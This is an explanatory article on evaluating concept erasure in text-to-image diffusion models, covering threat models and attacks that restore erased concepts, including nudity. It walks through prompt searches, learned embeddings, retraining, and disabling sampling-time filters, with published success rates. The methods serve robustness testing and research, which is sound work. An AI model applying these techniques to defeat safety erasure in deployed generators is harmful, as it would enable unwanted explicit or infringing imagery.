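# Which attackers a test of unlearned image generators should cover: black-box, adaptive and combined prompt-and-image attacks

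## How concepts are erased from image generators, and how the erasure is attacked

Concept erasure, or unlearning, alters a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as churches, a particular painter's style, or nudity. Some methods change the generator itself, while others change only the procedure that generates images from it. In both cases, the result is called the *erased model* and the original generator is called the *base model*. Most research concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the *prompt*) into a picture, and most experiments use versions of Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run.

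Before concept erasure, developers tried filtering a model's output and retraining it on filtered data. The first version of Stable Diffusion shipped with a filter that blocked explicit images, but its code and its *weights* (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model does) were public, so any user could switch the filter off. Version 2.0 was trained from scratch on a picture collection stripped of explicit images, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran the 4,703 prompts of a benchmark of inappropriate requests through both versions. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0. Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), instead edits the finished model in 1,000 small training steps and requires only the name of the concept.

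The word "unlearning" comes from a neighbouring field that tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training records. In principle, researchers in that field can compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without those records. Erasing a concept such as churches is less well defined because, as Gandikota and colleagues point out, the model learned the concept from a large and unknown part of its training data, so nobody can say which pictures to leave out. Researchers therefore judge an erased model by its outputs. Simply asking for a church is a weak test. If the model produces a meadow, the method has blocked that request, but another wording or another kind of input may still produce a church. An attack is an organised search for such an input.

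### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that Stable Diffusion follows. Because images are large, the design works on compressed versions of them. An *encoder* shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the *latent*, and a *decoder* turns the latent back into an image that looks nearly the same. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The model generates new images entirely as latents, which the decoder then converts to pixels.

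The part that does the inventing is a network that removes noise. To train it, one takes a picture with a caption, compresses the picture to its latent $z_0$, and mixes in a grid of random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ tells how far the mixing has gone. At small $t$ the value $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the latent is almost clean; at the last step it is close to 0 and only noise remains. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption $y$, which a text encoder $\tau$ has turned into numbers, and it has to output the noise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to push down the average squared error of that output:

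$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over pictures, captions, noise grids and steps. The loss depends only on how accurately the network identifies the noise that was added, not on what the picture shows or how beautiful it is. But under heavy noise a church is barely visible, and a network can't separate it from the noise well unless its weights encode a lot about how churches look. The network therefore learns to draw churches by learning to remove noise from pictures of them. This ability shares its weights with the ability to draw towers, stone and sky, which is one reason it is hard to remove. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes the representations of concepts in these models as complex and entangled.

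The text encoder (in Stable Diffusion, usually the one from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions) first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an *embedding*, and processes these lists into a conditioning code. The denoising network receives this code through its *cross-attention* layers. In each of these layers, every location in the latent grid produces a query, every token produces a key and a value, and the layer mixes the values into the grid according to how well the keys match the queries. Two weight matrices in each layer produce the keys and values from the text, so everything the prompt contributes to the picture passes through these matrices.

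Generation runs the trained network on a grid with no picture in it. The sampler, the procedure that draws images from the model, begins with pure random noise, the *starting latent*, and the network predicts the noise in it. Since there is nothing there but noise, the prediction amounts to a guess at what picture might be hidden underneath, given the prompt. The sampler takes away a part of the predicted noise, feeds the result back in, and repeats this some tens of times, until the grid holds a clean latent for the decoder. Stable Diffusion also exaggerates the influence of the prompt at every step. The network makes one prediction with the prompt's code $c$ and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler moves past the first, away from the second:

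$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big],\qquad s>1$$

This trick is called classifier-free guidance, and erasure methods make use of it in reverse.

Early samplers added a pinch of fresh noise after each step, so that one starting latent could end in many different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network works without it. Their sampler, DDIM, uses the predicted noise to compute the clean latent that the prediction implies, and then moves to the next lower noise level along a fixed path:

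$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Without the fresh noise, only the starting latent is random, so the same prompt, settings and starting latent always give the same picture. *Inversion* runs the process backwards, computing from a finished picture a starting latent from which the model will reproduce it. Song and colleagues tested this on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The average squared error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.014 with 10 steps in each direction and 0.0001 with 500.

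### Where a user can put something in

A prompt is the most familiar way to request a concept from an image generator, but it is a string of tokens from a fixed dictionary, so it can only select among embeddings that already exist. The numbers inside an embedding, though, can take any value. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) used this in a technique called Textual Inversion. They took three to five pictures of an object, put a made-up word into sentences such as "A photo of S", and searched for the embedding of that word that minimised the ordinary training loss on those pictures, keeping the model's weights fixed. The search took 5,000 steps and produced a single *learned embedding*, which can be used in new sentences like any other word. Captions that people had written for the same objects described the main features but lost finer ones that the learned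 embedding kept, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. A learned embedding is a problem for erasure because it need not lie anywhere near the name of the concept.

Many systems also accept an input image. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) described the basic procedure in *SDEdit*, which partially noises the user's picture and then runs the denoiser from that point. The user chooses how much noise to add on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the input comes back unchanged, and at 1 the output is a random picture. For coarse paintings of rooms and churches, Meng and colleagues got good results between 0.3 and 0.6. Their models worked on pixels and took no prompt. The image-to-image mode of latent models applies the same procedure to the encoded picture and also takes a prompt, so part of the content comes from the image and the prompt doesn't have to describe it.

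Finally, the software normally draws the starting latent at random, and the user at most picks the number (the *seed*) that determines the draw. But someone who runs the model on their own machine can supply any starting latent, including one obtained by inverting a photograph.

A website usually lets an attacker enter a prompt, often upload an image, and perhaps set the seed, but it seldom accepts a raw embedding or latent. An attacker who has downloaded the model's weights can supply all of these inputs.

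### What erasure methods change

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods by how they change the output: further training, a one-off calculation, or intervention while the image is being made. Two more groups are worth listing separately here: methods that train against attacks and methods that prune the model.

*Fine-tuning* means further training of a finished model, and ESD is the standard example. It keeps a frozen copy of the base model with weights $\theta^*$ and trains a second copy to make this prediction whenever the prompt names the concept $c$:

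$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The bracketed term comes from classifier-free guidance, but with a minus sign in front. Guidance pushes the picture towards the prompt, so with the sign reversed, the frozen copy's predictions train the new model to move away from it, with a strength of $\eta$. The method needs no training pictures because the model generates its own. Gandikota and colleagues offer two variants. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, and it removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt mentions his name while leaving other painters' styles mostly intact. ESD-u retrains the other layers of the denoiser and removes parts of the style from all pictures, including those in other painters' styles. They recommend ESD-u for objects and nudity, which can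 appear in a picture even when the prompt doesn't name them.

This objective covers only the concept's own name and the latents the model passes through when it starts from random noise and is prompted with that name. It has no term for other embeddings that lead to the same pictures, or for latents computed from a photograph of a church. The training may well carry over to such inputs, since the weights are shared, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

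*Closed-form edits* skip the training loop. They go straight to the cross-attention matrices that turn text into keys and values, and solve for new ones. In the simplest form, with $W_0$ for the old matrix, the method looks for the $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert W c_{\text{erase}}-W_0 c_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2$$

so that the code for "Van Gogh" now yields what the code for "artist" used to yield. Additional terms hold the matrix in place for other concepts. A problem of this type has an exact solution, and a computer finds it in one calculation. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) handles several concepts at once in this way, and MACE, which combines the edit with small add-on modules, removes up to 100, according to Kim and Qi. These edits sit at the entrance for words. An input that brings its content in by another entrance meets a denoiser that is otherwise much as it was.

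*Training against attacks* commonly works as a two-stage loop, as Yin and colleagues describe it. The first stage searches for an embedding that makes the current model produce the concept again, and the second changes the weights so that this embedding stops working. AdvUnlearn applies the second stage to the text encoder, while Receler trains a light eraser module inside the cross-attention layers. According to *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), STEREO first searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model with what the search found. The loop can only remove what the search finds, and searching takes a lot of compute, so the methods limit it. Yin and colleagues tested the effect of this by running a 10-step search on three partially erased ESD models with 100, 10 or 1 random noise samples in total, and scoring how closely the resulting images matched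 the concept. For Van Gogh's style, the scores were 27.27 with 100 samples, 27.24 with 10 and 24.77 with one. For churches, they were 25.23, 24.32 and 23.95. A search with too few samples finds embeddings that lie further from the concept, and the defence then trains against those. Yin and colleagues propose their own method to fix this problem, so they have an interest in showing that it exists, but the measurement is simple.

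*Pruning* methods such as ConceptPrune find the weights that contribute most to a concept and set them to zero, without retraining the rest.

*Intervention at sampling time* leaves the model's weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a term to the guidance formula that steers each step away from unwanted content. SAFREE suppresses the parts of the prompt's embeddings that point towards such content. Later gated methods attach a small module that should activate only when the concept comes up, so that other images stay the same. This can suit a website, because the operator controls the sampler. But anyone who has the model files can run the base model without the extra term, so a method like SLD offers no more protection against them than the old filter did.

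### What counts as success

The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, or ASR, the share of attempts in which a *judge* finds the erased concept in the output:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{attempts in which the judge finds the concept}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

The judge is normally an automatic classifier or detector. Metric names vary between papers, sometimes confusingly. Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" is in effect an ASR: it counts the images that still show the concept, so a lower value means better erasure.

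The formula doesn't define an attempt, and the definition varies between papers, so an ASR can't be compared with others unless its unit is stated. Suppose an attack brings back the concept in one image out of ten. If each image counts as an attempt, the ASR is 10%. If each prompt counts as an attempt, and succeeds when at least one of its ten images shows the concept, the ASR is about 65% (one minus 0.9 to the tenth power, assuming the images are independent).

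*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) measures attack success rate (ASR) as the share of prompts that produce the erased object. For each of four object classes, the researchers had a language model write 50 prompts and checked that the base model produced the object from them. An image classifier judged whether the object appeared. After ESD was used to erase churches, 7 of the 50 unmodified prompts still produced one, an ASR of 14%. Zhang and colleagues also count these seven prompts in the ASRs they report for their attacks, so an attack's own contribution is its ASR minus the unattacked rate.

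### The five parts of a threat model

An ASR is measured for a particular attacker. A *threat model* specifies that attacker's goal, knowledge, access, permitted inputs and budget. Zhang and colleagues describe all five for the church experiment, though not under these headings.

| Part | What it settles | The church experiment of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants to see in the output | An image that the classifier labels as a church |
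| Knowledge | What he knows about the defence | Which concept the model has lost; the attack makes no use of how the erasure works |
| Access | What he can read or compute | The weights of the erased model |
| Permitted inputs | What he may feed in | The original prompt with 3 extra tokens in front; seed and guidance stay fixed |
| Budget | How much he may spend | 40 optimisation steps per prompt, on average about half an hour of computing |

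Changing any row gives a different attacker and usually a different ASR. The permitted inputs are easy to overlook. This attacker can read every weight in the model, but he isn't the worst case, because he isn't allowed to upload an image, change the starting latent or enter an embedding that corresponds to no token.

A *white-box attacker* can read the erased model's weights and compute gradients through it to work out how to change an input to get closer to the attack's goal. A *black-box attacker* can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, but may prepare those inputs on a *surrogate model*, a different model they have full access to, and hope that they also work on the erased model.

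An *adaptive attack* is designed around the particular defence under test, while a *static attack* applies a fixed set of inputs, or a standard procedure, unchanged to every defence. This distinction is independent of how much access the attacker has to the model, though people often confuse the two. The attack of Zhang and colleagues needs full access to the weights, but it is static, because they ran the same procedure against five different erasure methods. An attacker can also adapt without access to the weights. Gandikota and colleagues write that ESD-x removes a style when the prompt names the artist. Someone who had read that paper and could only use the generator through a website could reasonably decide to leave out the name and describe the brushwork, which would be an adaptive black-box attack.

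Kim and Qi classify attacks only by whether they need access to the denoising network, and remark that such access is rare in real-world scenarios. That is fair for a model behind a website, but anyone who downloads a model has this access. Gandikota and colleagues had downloadable models in mind when they argued that erasure makes a model's weights safe to distribute. Which attacker is realistic depends on how the owner plans to release the model, so the choice of attacker has to come before the test.

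### Why a measured success rate is only a floor

Once the threat model is fixed, the risk under it can be defined. A threat model $T$ permits a certain set of attacks, $A(T)$: everything that an attacker with this goal, knowledge, access, range of inputs and budget could do. A real attacker will pick whichever works best. The risk is therefore the highest success rate in the whole set, and a tester who has tried some of the attacks knows only that

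$$R(T)=\sup_{a\in A(T)}\text{ASR}(a)\;\ge\;\max_{a\,\in\,\text{tried}}\text{ASR}(a)$$

The symbol "sup" means the highest value, or the value that the best attacks approach. The inequality holds because the best attack in a subset can't do better than the best of all attacks. Most problems with published robustness figures come from treating the highest value for a subset as an upper bound for all attacks, when it is a lower bound.

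In a hypothetical case, a company has erased lighthouses from its model and runs it behind a website that accepts a prompt and, optionally, a picture. The tester has 100 prompts about lighthouses, and the threat model allows 200 submissions for each. Plain requests produce a lighthouse for 3 prompts, a fixed list of rewordings for 11, and an automatic search over wordings for 24, so the company reports an ASR of 24%. A month later, someone combines the prompts with a rough sketch of a tower on a rock and gets lighthouses for 58. The model hasn't changed and the threat model always allowed pictures, so the risk was already at least 58% when the company published its figure.

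The company could have learned more from the first three results. Suppose the search had failed on 5 of the 11 prompts for which rewordings succeeded. An attacker can try the list of rewordings first and then the search. If both fit into 200 submissions, this combined attack is also permitted, and its success rate is 29%. Taking only the best single attack for each threat model can therefore understate the success rate, even on the tester's own data.

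A low white-box result does not show that the black-box risk is low. Whoever holds the weights can do anything an outsider can, so with the other four parts equal, the white-box risk is at least as high as the black-box risk. But a test result is only a lower bound on the white-box risk, so it sets no upper limit on the black-box risk. Suppose the lighthouse company also runs a white-box search for prompts and measures 30%. The white-box risk is then at least 30%, and the black-box risk could also be higher than 30%. The other parts are not equal in this case either, because the white-box search used only text, while the outsider with the sketch used a picture and reached 58%.

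The church experiment shows the same pattern with real numbers. A tester who used only plain prompts would have reported 14% for ESD. The optimised prompt attack P4D raised that to 56%, and the attack of Zhang and colleagues raised it to 60%. The figure could be higher still, since both attacks were confined to text. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD's erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", a claim that covers every attack possible with the weights. Later that year, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* reported that learned embeddings, trained on ESD models, brought the erased art styles back.

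A high ASR shows that the model is at least that vulnerable, apart from errors by the judge and chance in a small sample. A low ASR has to be read together with the list of attacks used, because further attacks could raise it. No number of failed attacks can establish an upper bound on the model's vulnerability. That would take a proof covering every permitted input, and Kim and Qi list such certified robustness among the directions for future work.

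## Attackers who hold the model's weights

A white-box attacker's success depends on what the threat model lets him change. It may limit him to searching for words, let him feed in embeddings that match no word, or let him retrain the model. Each permission includes the one before it, so the risk from the best possible attack cannot fall as the attacker gains permissions. Measured success rates sometimes do fall, because each measurement covers only the attacks that one search found.

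### Searching for words

Gradient methods make small changes, but a prompt can change only by swapping whole tokens. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an attack called P4D, which keeps a sequence of vectors that can vary continuously. At each step, P4D builds a prompt from the token embeddings nearest to those vectors, computes the gradient for that prompt, and applies it to the vectors. The prompt changes only when a different token becomes nearest to one of the vectors, which may take many steps. Because the prompt is always built from tokens in the dictionary, the search ends with one that anyone can type.

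P4D uses the base model to tell the search where to go. The attacker picks a prompt $c$ that makes the base model draw the concept, lets it draw the picture, and mixes noise into the picture's latent to get $z_t$. Both models then predict the noise in this same latent, the base model (weights $\theta^*$) with the original prompt and the erased model (weights $\theta$) with a candidate prompt $c'$. The search looks for the candidate that brings the two predictions together:

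$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c')\rVert_2^2\right]$$

If the predictions agreed at every noise level, the two models would follow the same path from the same starting latent and produce the same picture. The attack therefore needs the weights of both models and a prompt that works on the base model, but no outside pictures.

UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack of Zhang and colleagues from the church experiment, does without the base model. It rests on the fact that a diffusion model can double as a classifier. To find out which caption fits a picture, one adds noise to the picture and checks which caption helps the model most in predicting that noise. With $\mathcal{E}(x,c)$ for the average squared error on picture $x$ under caption $c$, and all captions equally likely beforehand, the probability of caption $c_i$ is

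$$p_\theta(c_i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(-\mathcal{E}(x,c_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\mathcal{E}(x,c_j)\right)}$$

The attacker takes a picture of a church and searches for the prompt $c'$ that the erased model, used as a classifier, would assign to it. The errors of the competing captions don't depend on $c'$, so he raises the probability by lowering the error of $c'$ alone:

$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c')\rVert_2^2\right]$$

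$x_t$ is the noised latent of the target picture and $\epsilon$ is the added noise. This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and optimizes the prompt. The attacker needs the unlearned model's weights and a target picture. The source of the picture matters little. On a model from which ESD had erased churches, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 60% both with target pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the base model, and with pictures from version 2.1. In the published version of the paper, they also report competitive results with pictures from the Internet.

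Leaving out the second model saves time: the object experiments took about 31 minutes per prompt, compared with 44 for P4D. The two attacks have similar success rates. Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts per object, so the difference between 56% and 60% on churches is two prompts. On Van Gogh's style, P4D succeeded on one more prompt, 78% against 76%, when an image counted as a success if the artist was among the judge's top three guesses. For a threat model, the difference in required access matters more than the difference in ASR.

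Even with the weights, an attacker's search can work poorly. Chin and colleagues also attacked defences that act at sampling time, such as Safe Latent Diffusion, and found that for some of the defences they tested, the search worked better with the defence switched off. The prompts it found that way still worked once the defence was back on. The researchers call this "information obfuscation". A tester who runs the gradient search through the complete defended system may therefore get a lower ASR only because the defence spoils the gradients.

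### Learning an embedding that is no word

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* drops the requirement that the input be text. Its attack runs Textual Inversion on the erased model, learning an embedding from a few pictures of the concept. The paper calls this Concept Inversion, and later papers call it CCE, from the initials of the title. (It has nothing to do with inversion in the sense of computing a starting latent.)

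The loss is the same as in UnlearnDiffAtk. Only the set of candidates is larger:

$$\min_{v\in\mathbb{R}^d}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,v)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Every token's embedding is a point in $\mathbb{R}^d$, so for the same number of slots in the sentence, the best free vector does at least as well on this loss as the best token, and may do much better. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an embedding has 768 numbers and the dictionary holds about 49,000 tokens. Three free slots allow about 120 trillion token combinations, which is a lot to search, but they are all isolated points.

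A closed-form edit such as UCE shows why the space in between matters. It redirects the code for "church", but the denoiser would still draw a church if the old keys and values for "church" arrived. The attacker wants some other code $c'$ for which, in all the edited layers at once,

$$W c'\approx W_0\,c_{\text{church}}$$

There may be no sentence in any language whose code satisfies this. A vector that can take any value in 768 dimensions is much more likely to come close. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* interprets its results similarly, arguing that erasure acts as a kind of input filter and that the model can still produce the concept from new embeddings.

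The paper's attacker has the erased weights, knows the erasure method, can find example pictures with an image search, and has moderate computing power. He may not change the weights. The authors tested every erasure method for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023, seven in all. Four of their ten objects also appear in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, so the results for ESD can stand side by side:

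| Object erased with ESD | Plain prompts | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Object's name in a fixed sentence | Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% | 0.8% | 87.4% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% | 0.3% | 59.7% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% | 0.8% | 57.0% |

The first three columns of figures give the share of 50 different prompts that succeeded, and the last two give the share of 500 images made from one simple sentence. Both groups used the same type of image classifier to judge success. "A photo of" something is probably an easier request than 50 varied descriptions, so part of Concept Inversion's lead may come from the difference in prompts. But the lead is 24 to 40 points on all four objects, and for churches its 87.4% is above the 79.6% that the base model reaches when asked for a church by name.

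Across all ten objects, the average for ESD rose from 0.2% to 60.1%, and for UCE from 2.9% to 59.4%. Safe Latent Diffusion went from 23.0% to 79.5%, slightly above the base model's 77.9%. With Forget-Me-Not, a fine-tuning method, Concept Inversion brought back parachutes in 93.4% of images but churches in none. Zhang and colleagues got churches from a Forget-Me-Not model with 96% of their optimised prompts. The two models can't have been equally well erased, since plain requests already produced churches 52% of the time in one study and 0% in the other. Even so, Concept Inversion's failure to bring back churches doesn't show that the model had lost the concept.

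### Retraining the erased model

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* excludes changes to the weights from its threat model on the grounds that they make the attack trivial, since anyone with enough pictures of churches can teach a model to draw churches. That is true, so a test of retraining is informative only if it records how much training was needed and where the training signal came from.

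The most recent attack of this kind is described by Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*. Their attacker has the erased weights, the name of the concept, enough computing power to update the model, and the public checkpoint of the base model. He doesn't need to know how the erasure was done. They state plainly that this is "not an erased-model-only attack". The base model first generates 40 pictures of the concept. On noised versions of these pictures, the attacker trains the erased model towards this target:

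$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)+\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

This is the training target of ESD with the sign before the bracket reversed, so it pulls the model back towards the concept. With $\eta=1$ the target equals the base model's prediction. Tae and colleagues use $\eta=3$, which puts the target well beyond that prediction. They apply the same formula to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and to FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator with a different architecture that predicts a velocity (a direction of movement) instead of noise.

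For art styles they used 50 prompts per painter, one image per prompt, and counted a success when the painter was among the judge's three best guesses. These are averages over three erasure methods:

| Model and erased style | Erased model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Van Gogh | 9.3% | 48.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Picasso | 16.0% | 85.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev, Van Gogh | 5.3% | 22.0% |
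| FLUX.1-dev, Picasso | 11.3% | 73.3% |

For everyday objects such as fruit, cars and towers, erased with ESD, the rate rose from 1% to 56% on Stable Diffusion and from 10% to 51% on FLUX. Averaged over six erasure methods, the share of images with explicit nudity rose from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion and from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX. The unerased FLUX model produces nudity in only 19.7% of images when given the same prompts, so retraining with $\eta=3$ did more than undo the erasure, and the ASR can't be used to measure how much of the concept the erasure had left behind.

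The attack needs little compute. One update takes about 2.4 minutes per concept on Stable Diffusion and 5 minutes on FLUX, using a single data-centre processor, and then works for any number of prompts. The prompt searches in the same comparison took up to 52 minutes per prompt.

Tae and colleagues also report that their attack beats P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk almost everywhere. But against Van Gogh's style erased with ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they measured 8% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 30% for P4D, while Zhang and colleagues had measured 76% and 78% with the same kind of judge and also with 50 prompts. In several of the newer comparisons, the prompt attacks even score below the plain prompts, which an attacker could always have used instead. The recovery by retraining is convincing on its own, but its lead over prompt searches may be due in good part to prompt searches that ran poorly.

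Earlier retraining attacks were each tied to one architecture. Tae and colleagues describe two from 2025. ReFLUX trains small add-on matrices for FLUX on a small set of real pictures of the erased concept. The attack in Liu and Zhang's *Erased or Dormant?* retrains Stable Diffusion towards a concept-directed noise prediction.

Erased concepts can also come back when nobody is trying to recover them. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) documents this after ordinary fine-tuning. In one experiment, MACE was used to erase automobiles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but after fine-tuning, a request for a photo of an airplane brought them back. In another, with ten celebrities erased, fine-tuning on only 50 samples for 1,000 steps led to a 16% resurgence, as measured by a celebrity detector, and 20 steps on 250 samples led to 12%. Resurgence increased with more samples and with more steps. Later work cites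 a related 2025 conference paper by George and colleagues, *The Illusion of Unlearning*, for the point that erasure after training can be superficial.

### One erased concept under three attacks

Each of these studies chose its own prompts and settings, so a comparison within one table is more informative than any comparison across papers. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) provides such a table for nudity. The paper introduces an erasure method, also called BARRIER, that limits how far the model's response to other content can shift. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for two white-box attacks and for Ring-A-Bell, a black-box attack that searches for prompts without using the erased model.

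| Model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE (learned embedding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (base) | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% |
| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% |
| UCE | 20.00% | 70.52% | 35.78% | 70.52% |
| MACE | 6.31% | 41.93% | 5.26% | 66.31% |
| RECE | 4.21% | 53.08% | 9.47% | 46.31% |
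| BARRIER | 3.15% | 37.89% | 16.84% | 13.68% |

Prompt attacks accurately test what an attacker can do by typing, but someone who downloads AdvUnlearn's weights can also attack it with a learned embedding. AdvUnlearn does best in both the white-box and black-box prompt searches, at 3.40% and 0.00%. A tester who ran only those searches would rank it slightly ahead of STEREO and report that the concept was almost gone. With a learned embedding, the concept returns in 66.31% of attempts against AdvUnlearn, compared with 4.21% against STEREO. AdvUnlearn's rate is the same as that of MACE, which has no training against attacks, and worse than RECE's.

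A likely reason is that AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser able to draw the concept. Prompts no longer lead to codes for the concept, but an embedding optimised through the altered encoder can still produce those codes. Someone with the files could also replace the altered encoder with the public original, which no column of the table covers.

STEREO's 4.21% needs the same caution as any other low figure. Miksa and colleagues expect low rates from AdvUnlearn and STEREO because both were "optimized directly against these attacks". A defence trained against a type of attack should do well on it, but the figure is weak evidence of how STEREO would handle an attack designed specifically for it, or one that supplies an image with the prompt, as RECALL does.

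The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. Against BARRIER, the prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds in 37.89% of attempts, while CCE, which learns an embedding, succeeds in only 13.68%, even though an embedding attacker has more inputs to choose from. UnlearnDiffAtk optimises a few tokens separately for each prompt, whereas CCE learns one embedding and uses it in every prompt. An attacker who can supply embeddings may also be able to supply words, in which case the risk is at least 37.89%. Running only CCE, on the assumption that it is the stronger attack, would understate that risk.

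All but four of the percentages in the table equal a whole number out of 95, which suggests a test set of 95 prompts. If so, AdvUnlearn's 66.31% is 63 prompts, and it leads STEREO by two prompts in the Ring-A-Bell column. The four exceptions, including AdvUnlearn's 3.40%, are all in the UnlearnDiffAtk column, so that column may combine results from different test sets. The gap between 3.40% and 66.31% is far too wide for a difference in test sets to matter.

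### When the base model is public

Almost everything in these experiments starts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone can download with all its concepts intact, so it is unclear why an attacker would spend half an hour per prompt on the erased version. This objection applies most strongly to Concept Score Relearning. Tae and colleagues limit their threat model to cases where the unerased checkpoint is still accessible, which means the attacker already has a model that can draw the concept.

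The objection is right about an erased copy of a public model. Erasure doesn't keep the concept from anyone determined to get it, whatever the ASR. But models are also released in other ways, and for some of those releases the public model is only a convenient stand-in.

The clearest case is a company that trains its own generator, erases a concept, and publishes only the erased weights, so attackers cannot download the base model. They then cannot run P4D or Concept Score Relearning as published, because both use the base model's predictions. They can still run UnlearnDiffAtk with a picture from elsewhere, run Concept Inversion with only example pictures, or fine-tune the model on photographs. The company has the base model and can run all the attacks before release. A successful P4D prompt should count against the model, because it is ordinary text that an outsider could find another way.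 A success with Concept Score Relearning should count less, because an outsider would need a substitute for the base model's predictions.

If the company keeps the weights and offers the generator through a website, only an employee, a thief or someone with leaked weights can run a white-box attack. Ordinary users have to attack through the website, using prompts or perhaps an embedding learned on a surrogate model. Customers who are allowed to fine-tune the hosted model are a separate concern, because a small amount of fine-tuning brought back the erased celebrities in *Unstable Unlearning*.

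Some people choose an erased model because they don't want the concept. A developer who fine-tunes an erased model on his own illustrations for a children's drawing app has no interest in the base model, even if it is public. He needs to know whether fine-tuning will make the concept return, and a retraining test gives him some evidence about that.

Finally, an attack can serve as an audit, for example when a painter asks for her style to be removed and the developer announces that it is no longer in the weights. The audit checks a claim about this model, so it doesn't matter whether somebody could get the style elsewhere. The attack should add as little information as possible, so that whatever appears in the picture must have come from the weights. Three tokens from a dictionary of 49,000 carry at most 47 bits, far too few to describe how a church looks. A learned embedding of 768 numbers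 carries about a kilobyte and a half at 16-bit precision. Concept Score Relearning rewrites the whole denoiser of Stable Diffusion, or 2.5 billion weights in FLUX, under the guidance of a model that can still generate the concept. It is the most powerful of these attacks, but its success is the weakest evidence that the concept was still in the weights, because the guiding model could have supplied it.

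Textual Inversion was invented to teach a model objects it had never seen, so even a kilobyte and a half of learned embedding may add a concept rather than recover it. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* tested this with two controls. It compared concepts that are well represented in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts that probably don't occur there. It also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one with a digit left out, and tried to recover the missing digit. In both experiments, Textual Inversion worked significantly worse when the training data lacked the concept. It might still produce a partial likeness in such cases, so an auditor who recovers a faint version of the painter's style can't be sure where it came from. A recovery rate near that of the base model, as with the ESD churches, is much harder to explain unless the model had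 kept the concept.

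## Black-box attackers who can only send prompts

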